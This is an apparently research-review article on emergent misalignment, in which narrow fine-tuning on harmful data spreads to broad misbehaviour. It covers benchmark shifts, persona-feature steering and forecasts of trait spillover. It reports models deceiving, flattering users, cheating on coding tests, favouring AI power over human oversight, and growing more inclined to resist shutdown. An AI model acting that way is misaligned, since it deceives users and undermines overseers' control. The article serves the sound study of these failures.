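If a model stereotypes people in 10% of its answers before training and 28% afterwards, the shift is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always shows the behaviour after training.

The average shift was 0.233 after training on harmful data and −0.023 in the controls. The prompts and the training method were the same, so the content of the answers must have caused most of the difference. The table gives each model's average over the 13 harmful datasets, with the changes in capability, coherence and refusals in percentage points:

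| Model | Shift towards misalignment | Capability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
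| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The capability column combines tests of science knowledge, maths and following instructions. Ministral lost 6.7 points, so part of its large shift may come from lost skill. Most of the other models lost little or no capability and still became more misaligned.

Lost capability could most easily be mistaken for a change in behaviour in the tests for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, where the judge compares each answer with a reference. A model that had forgotten a fact could fail such a test without becoming less honest. But these four behaviours shifted by 0.261 on average after training on harmful data, compared with −0.023 in the controls. Across all the trained models, the shifts correlated only weakly with lost capability, between −0.04 and −0.27.

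Fewer refusals can't explain the result either. For those four behaviours, Domingues and colleagues leave refusals out of the calculation. For the other behaviours, such as dangerous content, a refusal counts as a safe answer, so a model that refuses less can score worse. But both Gemma 3 models refused more often after training, and their average shifts were still above 0.2.

The results for anti-human sentiment are especially convincing. The questions test whether a model agrees with statements in favour of AI power or against human oversight, and forgetting facts would not make it agree with them. Before training, the misaligned rate was at most 0.6% in every model. Harmful training data shifted it by 23.2 percentage points on average, and the control data by 0.2 points.

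Falling coherence is harder to rule out, because the scores cover only coherent answers and some models gave about a quarter fewer of these after training. Domingues and colleagues checked this by recalculating the shifts using only questions with valid scores both before and after training. The new shifts correlated perfectly with the original ones.

Deception had the largest average shift, at 0.429, but this figure needs more caution. The benchmark puts models under pressure to lie, and the original models already lied in 40% to 70% of their answers. When the rate has little room to rise, a modest increase becomes a large shift. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate started at about 70% and rose by 12 points, which gave a shift of 0.425. The judges were also less reliable on deception. Their agreement with a human annotator was 0.44 and 0.36, compared with about 0.6 on average over all eight behaviours,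 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Changing the judge or the cut-offs barely changed how the models compared. The two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, ranked all eight models in the same order. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of cut-offs for coherence and misalignment, and only neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking changed places. The shifts typically varied by 3% to 12%, except for Qwen3.8-27B, whose shift was almost zero. This variation is much smaller than the threefold range that Gupta and colleagues found, probably because Domingues and colleagues averaged the judges' possible scores and measured changes over thousands of questions.

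Insecure code had surprisingly little effect in this benchmark. Models trained on it had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original experiment. The broader test did find a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, but insecure code is also the dataset without a properly matched control. The insecure-code and secure-code datasets share less than 5% of their prompts, and Ministral shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code alone. Part of the apparent effect of insecure code may therefore come from training on code in general. The GPT-4o result still stands, but it is a poor predictor of how the same 6,000 examples will affect an open model.

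The original eight questions are still useful as a quick test. The misalignment rate on them correlated at 0.84 with the average shift over the eight behaviours, and most of the variation followed one pattern, in which all eight behaviours rose or fell together. But among pairs of trained models with identical rates on this test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

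The benchmark also gives reason to doubt that larger models are always more vulnerable. Betley and colleagues cite two studies that found more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B, but Domingues and colleagues found slightly less in the larger model. They also found no clear relationship between size and misalignment across all eight models. The studies used different training data, and Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so small differences in the ranking could be due to chance.

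The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, had the smallest shifts, but they also barely learned the behaviours that the data taught directly. Their results therefore can't show whether newer models are better at preventing a narrow lesson from spreading. After training on made-up facts, their shifts in hallucination were 0.010 and 0.000, while those of the other six models ranged from 0.479 to 0.995. This check was rough because it used only 23 questions, on subjects absent from the training data. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture may have limited the LoRA adapter's influence, since the adapter changed the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

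## Why does a model learn more than the narrow lesson?

The control experiments show that harmful answers cause most of the spread, but they don't explain why a model trained on bad medical advice also changes its answers about money or marriage. Part of the reason is that the data fit both a narrow lesson and a broad one, as with the maths answers in capitalised Spanish. When a user asks about money, the model's answer depends on which lesson it happened to learn in training.

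Researchers disagree about why a model learns the broad lesson. The broad lesson may match a character the model has already learned, it may need a smaller change to the weights than the narrow lesson would, or it may come from losing earlier alignment training.

### A toy model with two features

A two-feature regression shows how a trait can spread without any of these. It is a toy and leaves out almost everything about a real language model. Suppose the strength of a trait in an answer is

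y = b·x_b + d·x_d,

where x_b is 1 for every prompt and x_d is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for all others. The weight b therefore affects every answer, and d affects only medical ones. Ten medical examples show the trait at full strength, so their target is 1. Ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large weights, minimises

10(1 − b − d)² + b² + d².

At the minimum, b and d both equal 10(1 − b − d), which gives b = d = 10/21 = 0.476. The trait appears at strength 0.952 on medical prompts and 0.476 on a question about cooking, although no example mentioned cooking.

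A solution that used only d would keep the trait out of the cooking answer, but its total loss would be nearly twice as large, because the squared penalty is higher for one large weight than for two smaller ones with the same total. Without the penalty, the trait would still reach the cooking answer, because gradient descent starting from zero would still divide the weight equally, at 0.5 each.

Ten contrasting examples, with non-medical prompts and a target of 0, add 10b² to the loss. A large b now raises the loss, so training relies mainly on d instead. The table also shows the result without contrasting examples when the general feature is twice as strong, with x_b equal to 2 on every prompt.

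| Training data | b | d | Trait on medical prompts | Trait on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten medical examples | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.952 | 0.476 |
| Ten medical and ten contrasting examples | 0.076 | 0.840 | 0.916 | 0.076 |
| Ten medical examples, general feature twice as strong | 0.392 | 0.196 | 0.980 | 0.784 |

The contrasting examples almost stop the leak, but they also raise d, so they confine the trait without removing it. Clean data can strengthen a hidden trait, as the extra bird names did for the user called Michael.

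A real model has a vast number of overlapping features, and training can change the features as well as their weights. It also has no single feature that is on for medical questions and off for everything else. The toy model treats all traits alike, so it can't explain why training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the same code did not when the prompts requested it for a class.

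*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) makes a similar argument about real networks that process both images and text. It divides a model's internal state into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. If all the training answers use a narrow vocabulary, shifting the constant part towards that vocabulary lowers the loss on every example. The paper offers this as motivation, not proof, but it suggests why training would favour a general change over many specific ones.

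### A character the model already knows

According to the persona account, narrow training strengthens a character that the model learned in pre-training. To predict text well, a model has to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains and cynics. If the training answers are bad medical advice, becoming more like a villain makes all of them more probable. It also changes how the model answers questions about other subjects, such as money and marriage.

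The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, where Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They had the model write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any subject caused broad misalignment, while training on correct ones did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

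To find what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. It approximates the activations h as

h ≈ Σ fᵢ·vᵢ,

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features to choose from but could use only 64 for each token, which encourages features that people can interpret. The researchers trained it on activations from GPT-4o before post-training, because they expected the relevant features to form in pre-training.

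They then compared average feature strengths before and after the narrow training, using 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and added each one's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, a technique called activation steering. Ten features stood out for causing misalignment with no more than 10% of answers becoming incoherent.

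The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal. In chats, it responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, especially those that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in this experiment. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

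Steering gives stronger evidence than this correlation, because it worked in both directions. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The correction was nearly complete for the model trained on insecure code but only partial for the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI also notes that when steering was strong enough to cause misalignment, the answers sometimes became incoherent or stopped abruptly.

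No single feature explained all the harm. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with some of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. No trained model showed the same mix of bad behaviours that steering with any one feature produced. The description "a villain" therefore simplifies even this study's results.

A reinforcement learning experiment also supports the persona account. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so the model probably drew on something it had already learned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to other characters that weren't ChatGPT.

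The persona account fits models trained on human-written data less well, because the toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive in them. Training on human answers that GPT-4o had lightly edited, sometimes almost imperceptibly, caused less misalignment and incoherence than training on the unedited answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the human writing style disrupted the model, which would be a different problem from learning a bad character.

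Further training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the insecure-code model's misalignment score from about 15% to almost zero. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Training on another subject mainly suppressed the wider misalignment and left more of the narrow lesson in place. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

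Checking the data before training would also help, although the share of bad data needed to cause misalignment depended on the subject. With 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the toxic persona feature had already risen with 5% bad data, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

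Similar features exist outside OpenAI's models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found them in four models with downloadable weights. Steering a model with a single feature caused misalignment rates of up to 62%, and could also bring misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

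The account may also apply to less sinister traits. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to play evil, sycophantic or hallucinating characters in one subject, then tested them on others, such as health and car maintenance. All three characters carried over, the sycophantic and hallucinating ones more strongly than the evil one.

### What every chat prompt shares

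In the toy model, the trait spreads through a feature present in every prompt. In chat models, an obvious candidate for this feature is the short marker that the software places before every assistant reply, whatever the subject.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the features that weakened after training on bad advice. The feature that weakened most is also the most active one on the last token of this marker. It seems to represent ChatGPT's usual helpful manner, and text steered towards it is clear and practical. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent.

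This feature plays a different role from the toxic persona. Many of the features that could correct a misaligned model caused little misalignment when researchers suppressed them in the original model. Training on bad advice therefore seems both to strengthen bad characters and to weaken the helpful one that would normally hold them back.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether a shared assistant character carries behaviour from one context to another. They varied the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, and taught models four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on coding tests. With 15 system prompts and two base models, this gave 120 trained models. For each, they measured

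narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and did so in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Habits tended to stay narrower when the training prompt had moved the model's activations further from their default before training. The average correlation between this distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

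To locate the habits, Zhao and colleagues replaced some of a trained model's activations with those of the untrained model. Habits that had spread widely depended more on the markers before the assistant's reply, while those that had stayed narrow depended more on the system prompt. We would expect this if the markers act as the general feature does in the toy model.

They also directly reduced the distance between the model's state under a "playful mentor" prompt and its default state. Before teaching a habit under the mentor prompt, they trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under that prompt as it would with no system prompt. This moved the mentor's state close to the default, and the habits taught afterwards spread further. The narrowness of flattery fell from 26.0 points to 5.6, and that of cheating from 18.5 to −0.1. For goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so a shared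 assistant character can't be the only influence. These experiments measured spread between system prompts. The same markers could plausibly carry a trait from medicine to cooking, but the experiments did not test this.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found features shared across subjects. It measured how narrow training changed two Qwen models' activations on training and test prompts, recorded before the models began to answer. The main directions of change on the training prompts could largely reconstruct the changes on individual test prompts. With 128 directions, the reconstructed and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means they point the same way.

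Test prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also changed in more similar ways. At a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. The results support the idea that training changes something many prompts share, but they don't show that the shared part is a character. The other accounts would predict much the same results.

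### Is it a single bad character?

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports evidence that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had a bad character shared across subjects before any narrow training. The model read the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious. The differences in activations between the two readings gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, including code. These sets overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones score less than 0.001.

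Blocking these shared directions throughout training on bad data reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the model trained with them blocked didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either. The directions may therefore be part of how a model learns that behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment.

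Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment was strongest on questions that the original model represented similarly to the training data. They argue that this is evidence against the model having adopted a general evil persona, which should make it evil on all questions. They compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models when only told to act evil. The average correlation between harmfulness and a question's distance from the training data in these representations was −0.745 after training and only −0.082 with the instruction.

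That second average combines very different results. With the evil instruction, the correlation was −0.663 for Olmo and +0.693 for Gemma. Olmo therefore showed the same pattern when instructed to be a villain as when trained into one. A character can also be stronger in some contexts than in others, so uneven misalignment rules out a complete change of personality but not a persona feature.

Li and colleagues' evidence against a single misalignment direction is harder to rebut. They extracted misalignment directions from Olmo models trained on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and insecure code. The medical and financial directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from it raised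 them to 15.28%.

Much of the difference in how widely misalignment spreads seems to come from the form of the data. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as Python functions, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The advice versions caused much more misalignment than the code versions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that the kind of task affects the spread more than the subject does. Models trained to be bad tutors gave more misaligned answers to tutoring questions, across subjects, than models trained to write bad critiques.

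The shared bad character may therefore be specific to giving advice. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found even less in common between subjects, with their directions for misalignment nearly at right angles to each other. Several partly related characters fit these results better than one general bad character.

### Does the broad lesson need a smaller change?

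The small-update account is based on changes to the weights and doesn't require the model to adopt a character. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2026 that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one subject, and that the result is more stable. The size of the change is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Similarly, in the toy example, splitting the work between two features takes a smaller total change than relying on the medical feature alone.

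A KL penalty can force a model to learn a narrow version of the lesson. But according to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, the misalignment then spreads after even a little further training without the penalty. Because the narrow solution is so unstable, training without the penalty is unlikely to produce it in the first place.

This account is compatible with the persona account. A well-established character could reduce how much the weights need to change to reach the broad solution, as in the last row of the toy table, where a stronger general feature reduced the total change needed and increased the leak. If the prompt already includes an instruction to show the trait, the weights might similarly need to change less.

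If a good narrow solution exists but training tends to miss it, training the model differently might find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on general questions than the other.

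On the standard set of 24 questions, the largest apparent alignment advantage from a training schedule was about 16 points out of 100. It shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and 1.5 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour, so most of it was probably noise. The schedules affected alignment mainly by changing how thoroughly the model learned the bad advice. On the 320 questions, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84.

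A developer is therefore unlikely to fix the problem by adjusting the learning rate alone. The search is a weaker test of the small-update account, because it covered one model and one dataset, without measuring how much the weights changed. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the runs may not have reached meaningfully different solutions.

### Does the model lose its earlier alignment?

The erosion account explains the problem as a kind of forgetting. A pre-trained model can write harmful text, and post-training teaches it not to. If the same internal mechanism discourages both insecure code and harmful advice, training the model to write insecure code could weaken that mechanism everywhere.

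*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pre-trained model, the assistant made from it, and that assistant after training on insecure code. The assistant gave a low probability to a reply expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans. The other two gave it much higher probabilities, which were very similar to each other.

Giordani then defined an "alignment direction" as the average difference between the assistant's activations and the pre-trained model's. In the early layers, the insecure-code model resembled the assistant along this direction, but in deeper layers it moved back towards the pre-trained model. The direction includes everything that post-training changed, including tone and chat format, so the movement could partly reflect the loss of the assistant's tone and format.

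Giordani also found that insecure code produced very different training signals from the same code requested for teaching. Giordani subtracted a mean from the signals before comparing them, which can exaggerate a contrast, and doesn't present them as proof of cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measured how far the first training step on each dataset pushed a smaller Qwen model towards misaligned answers. The insecure code pushed it only about 7% further than the teaching code did.

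Kaczér and colleagues point out that training on harmless data can also cause a little misalignment. This offers some support for the erosion account, since it is what we would expect if any further training makes a model forget. The OpenAI follow-up also fits a mild version of the account, because training on bad advice weakened the helpful assistant features and restoring one of them corrected the models.

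Models without safety training can also become misaligned in this way. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, mostly from a few narrow problems, and training on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version. The pre-trained Qwen model in the insecure-code experiment also changed, although it had no assistant training to lose.

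Narrow training seems unlikely to change a model's wider behaviour simply by undoing its post-training. If it did, narrowly trained models should score much like their pre-trained versions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two question by question. On the 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the typical score differed significantly in all seven comparisons. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, so one set explained only about 9% of the variation in the other. The comparison is rough because pre-trained models are poor at following instructions.

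### Which experiments could separate the accounts?

Domingues and colleagues describe the question as open, partly because differences between the experiments make it hard to test one account against another. But some of the accounts' predictions differ.

The erosion account doesn't explain why harmless traits spread. Losing alignment training would not explain why old bird names produced a 19th-century persona, or why Spanish capitals spread to ordinary chat. A familiar character or an easily learned general change could explain both.

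Another test spreads a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects. If the model infers what kind of speaker would write such answers, bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount on one. If the wider misalignment is only a by-product of many separate weight changes, using more subjects should weaken it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, training on four subjects caused more misalignment than combining the separate weight changes would predict, which favours the persona account. The result comes from one model with 14 billion weights.

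The persona account also predicts that training on insecure code requested for teaching should cause little broad misalignment, because such code is weak evidence about the assistant's character. In GPT-4o it caused none, but the same paper failed to reproduce this result in the smaller Qwen model. There, 4.5% to 8.0% of answers were misaligned after training on the teaching version, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the ordinary insecure code. Either small models make less use of the apparent intent behind the code, or the effect of intent was too weak to measure at these low rates.

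Another possibility is that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to test this but leaves it for future work. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while preserving its original answers to questionnaires in many different roles. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, a shift towards a bad character would be enough to explain the change.

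Needless caution would be another useful test. The physicians' grades in the earlier example add to the model's safety training, so erosion of that training would not explain hedging about bread. Either a cautious character or a small general change to the weights could cause it. To tell those two apart, researchers would also need to measure how large a weight change is needed to confine the caution to medicine, and whether that size depends on how strongly the model already represents a cautious speaker.

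## Can the spread be predicted before training?

A developer who knew in advance which traits would change could test and correct only those. At the prices assumed earlier, testing one trait with 100 expert-graded answers costs $2,500. Testing 24 traits would cost $60,000, while testing the three most likely to change would cost $7,500. With a forecast, the developer could also change the data before training instead of paying for a second run. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *Alignment Forecasting* that repeatedly retraining a model after it fails safety tests can overfit it to those tests.

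### The record of human prediction

Before publishing the insecure-code result, the researchers asked a small group of people to predict it, without revealing that they already had the answer. The group did not expect it. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, describes the survey in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the result.

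One failed prediction is weak evidence, since a result that everyone expected would have attracted less attention. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues ran a larger test in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). They used an automated search to produce thousands of small training sets, most with about 150 examples, that changed a model's behaviour in ways a reader would struggle to guess. One set contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. They asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read examples from these sets and choose which of eight behaviours each set would cause.

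The researchers were right in 63% of 168 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many training sets caused several of the eight behaviours and any of these counted as correct. About 67% of the sets made the trained model more likely to resist being shut down, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers' score. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer. If only the behaviour each set was designed to cause counts as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, the researchers 21% and random guessing 12.5%.

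The effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict, because the search favoured sets whose effects other AI models had failed to predict. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on the sets that those models predicted best, but only 5 points above chance on the sets that all of them missed.

### A matrix of 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues measured spillover (using their definition given earlier) between every pair of 24 traits. Their results form a matrix with a row for each trait they strengthened and a column for each trait they measured. The row for cooperation, for example, shows how the other 23 traits changed when the researchers made a model more cooperative.

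Hunter and colleagues strengthened each trait in four ways: with an instruction in the system prompt, with eight examples in the prompt, with supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and with reinforcement learning that used the judge's rating as the reward. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, so there were 240 runs. They dropped 24 because the intended trait barely changed. In the other 216, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the intended change.

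They then tried to forecast the fine-tuning results. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured spillover. A correlation of 1 means the forecast puts all the changes in the right order, and 0 means its order is unrelated to the real one.

| Forecast of the change in trait B after fine-tuning on trait A | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Change in B after the same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
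| Change in B when a system prompt asks the same model for A | 0.58 |
| Average change in B after fine-tuning the same model on other traits ("drift") | 0.58 |
| Change in B after reinforcement learning on A | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's prediction, with the best instructions | 0.35 |
| Change in B after fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlation between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
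| Change in A after fine-tuning on B | 0.18 |

Drift is the simple baseline, since it ignores which trait the developer is training. Only fine-tuning other models on the same data beat it. The system prompt matched drift and takes much less compute, because it doesn't require a set of earlier training runs on the same model. Examples in the prompt were less dependable, with a correlation of 0.67 for the base model and 0.16 for the assistant version.

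Drift predicts well because some traits shift regardless of what the training data teaches. After training, Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more often, show less concern for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests. Across the 24 traits, its drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. This supports a mild version of the erosion account, in which further training undoes part of the assistant training.

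The forecast from human psychology was based on the assumption that traits which occur together in people would also occur together in models. It was badly wrong for cooperation. Training models to cooperate made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, and raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations. Training them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. A developer who checked only the traits that seemed related to cooperation could easily miss the increase in compliance with harmful requests.

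Training a harmful trait and measuring what else changes also won't show a developer which harmless traits are risky to strengthen. Strengthening spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but strengthening power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry without any training. They steered three models towards dozens of behaviours and measured the effects on 67. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects were in opposite directions in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The size of a side effect depended mainly on the behaviour being measured, much as with drift. They correctly forecast its direction from the unsteered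 model in 68% to 78% of the cases their method flagged.

The differences between methods count against a strong persona account, in which training on a trait simply selects a character who has it. If that were right, the same character should appear, with the same other traits, whether the developer uses examples or rewards. But reinforcement learning results predicted the fine-tuning results at only 0.42, while they predicted reinforcement learning results on other models at 0.63. Part of the gap may come from the examples, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. In a separate experiment, training a Llama model on another model's answers usually moved its traits towards that model's. The results still fit a weaker persona account, because three groups of traits tended to move together in all three models and explained about half of the variation.

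Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. Some pairs, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are also related by definition, so it is easy to predict that they will change together.

### From one subject to another

Mukherjee and colleagues held the trait fixed and predicted how far it would spread to other subjects. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate for every model. For one or more models, they also varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it and the size of the LoRA adapter. After each run, they measured how often the trait appeared in the training subject and in other subjects such as cooking, home repair and finance.

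The two rates followed nearly the same line in all five models, once the researchers had converted them with the probit function Φ⁻¹. This function turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The line is

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in is the rate in the training subject, p_out is the rate in another subject, and α and β are constants for that pair of subjects. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If 84% of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the line predicts 0.1 on the bell curve for cooking, or 54%. If only 50% of the medical answers are unsafe, it predicts 31%.

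Changing the learning rate or the adapter's size mostly moved a model along the line. When the trait spread less, it was therefore mainly because the model had learned less of it. For flattery, the line was close to p_out = p_in, so a model that flattered users about law flattered them about finance almost as often.

To test the forecast on new models, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and predicted the fifth. They scored the forecasts with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the new model's average. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the forecast was worse than predicting the average. The R² values probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the learning rates differed by a factor of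 a million and some runs would have learned almost nothing. The 10-point error is a better guide to the accuracy a developer could expect.

The line also depends on how the answers are judged. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4% were rated unsafe using Mukherjee and colleagues' method, but only 4.3% using GPT-4o with the usual alignment and coherence rules. Each set of ratings produced a line, but a developer can't fit a line to ratings from the first method and use it to predict ratings from the second.

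It also assumes that training updates every layer of the model. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, unsafe advice spread to other subjects less than when they trained only the first three. They compared pairs of runs with similar rates of unsafe advice in the training subject. Where those rates were at least 50%, the median difference in other subjects was 28 percentage points. Across all the pairs, including many in which the models had learned little, it was only 2 points.

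This forecast is more accurate than those of Hunter and colleagues partly because it is easier to make. The developer already knows which trait to look for, and has trained the model and measured how strongly it learned that trait. Once the medical company knows how often warnings appear in medical answers, it could use the line to estimate how often they will appear in recipes. It couldn't use the line before training to predict that the model would also become more agreeable, which is the kind of change Hunter and colleagues tried to predict.

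### Forecasts from the data alone

Chen and colleagues made their forecasts before training the target model. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would meaningfully increase one of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy. A forecaster's score is how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

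Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Models predicting their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. This is consistent with the poor self-predictions in the table above.

A more structured method reached 0.801. One language model searches the dataset for harmful patterns, and another rates how consistently these patterns point towards the failure in question and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines these two ratings with how often the failure increased in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785 when given the same four numbers, so most of the improvement came from the numbers rather than the regression.

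The test was demanding because the five target models were stronger than any used to fit the regression, and the datasets were new. The method also beat the simple baselines, including a majority vote among 12 weaker models trained on the same data. In Hunter and colleagues' study, however, training other models on the same data gave the best forecast. The results may differ partly because a majority vote discards the size of each change.

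The method's accuracy is still too low for a developer to skip the tests it marks as safe. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, and the method was right 69.7% of the time on a test set balanced between the two outcomes. If it is equally accurate for both outcomes, it would flag about 39 of every 100 possible failures, and 15 of those would be real increases. The developer would skip the other 61 tests and miss 7 of the 22 real increases.

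Chen and colleagues measured the failures with multiple-choice questions, but a model's answers to these may not match what it does in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a public chat dataset, models trained on the remaining data did better on these questions. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error.

### What could a developer do with this today?

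The easiest first step is to prompt the model to show the trait. Before training on the physicians' grades, the medical company could tell its assistant to be extremely cautious, ask it general questions and score the answers for a wide range of traits. After training, it should first test the traits whose scores the prompt changed most. Li and colleagues found that training has less effect on prompts that lie further from the training data in the original model's activations, so the company could use that distance to help choose the questions.

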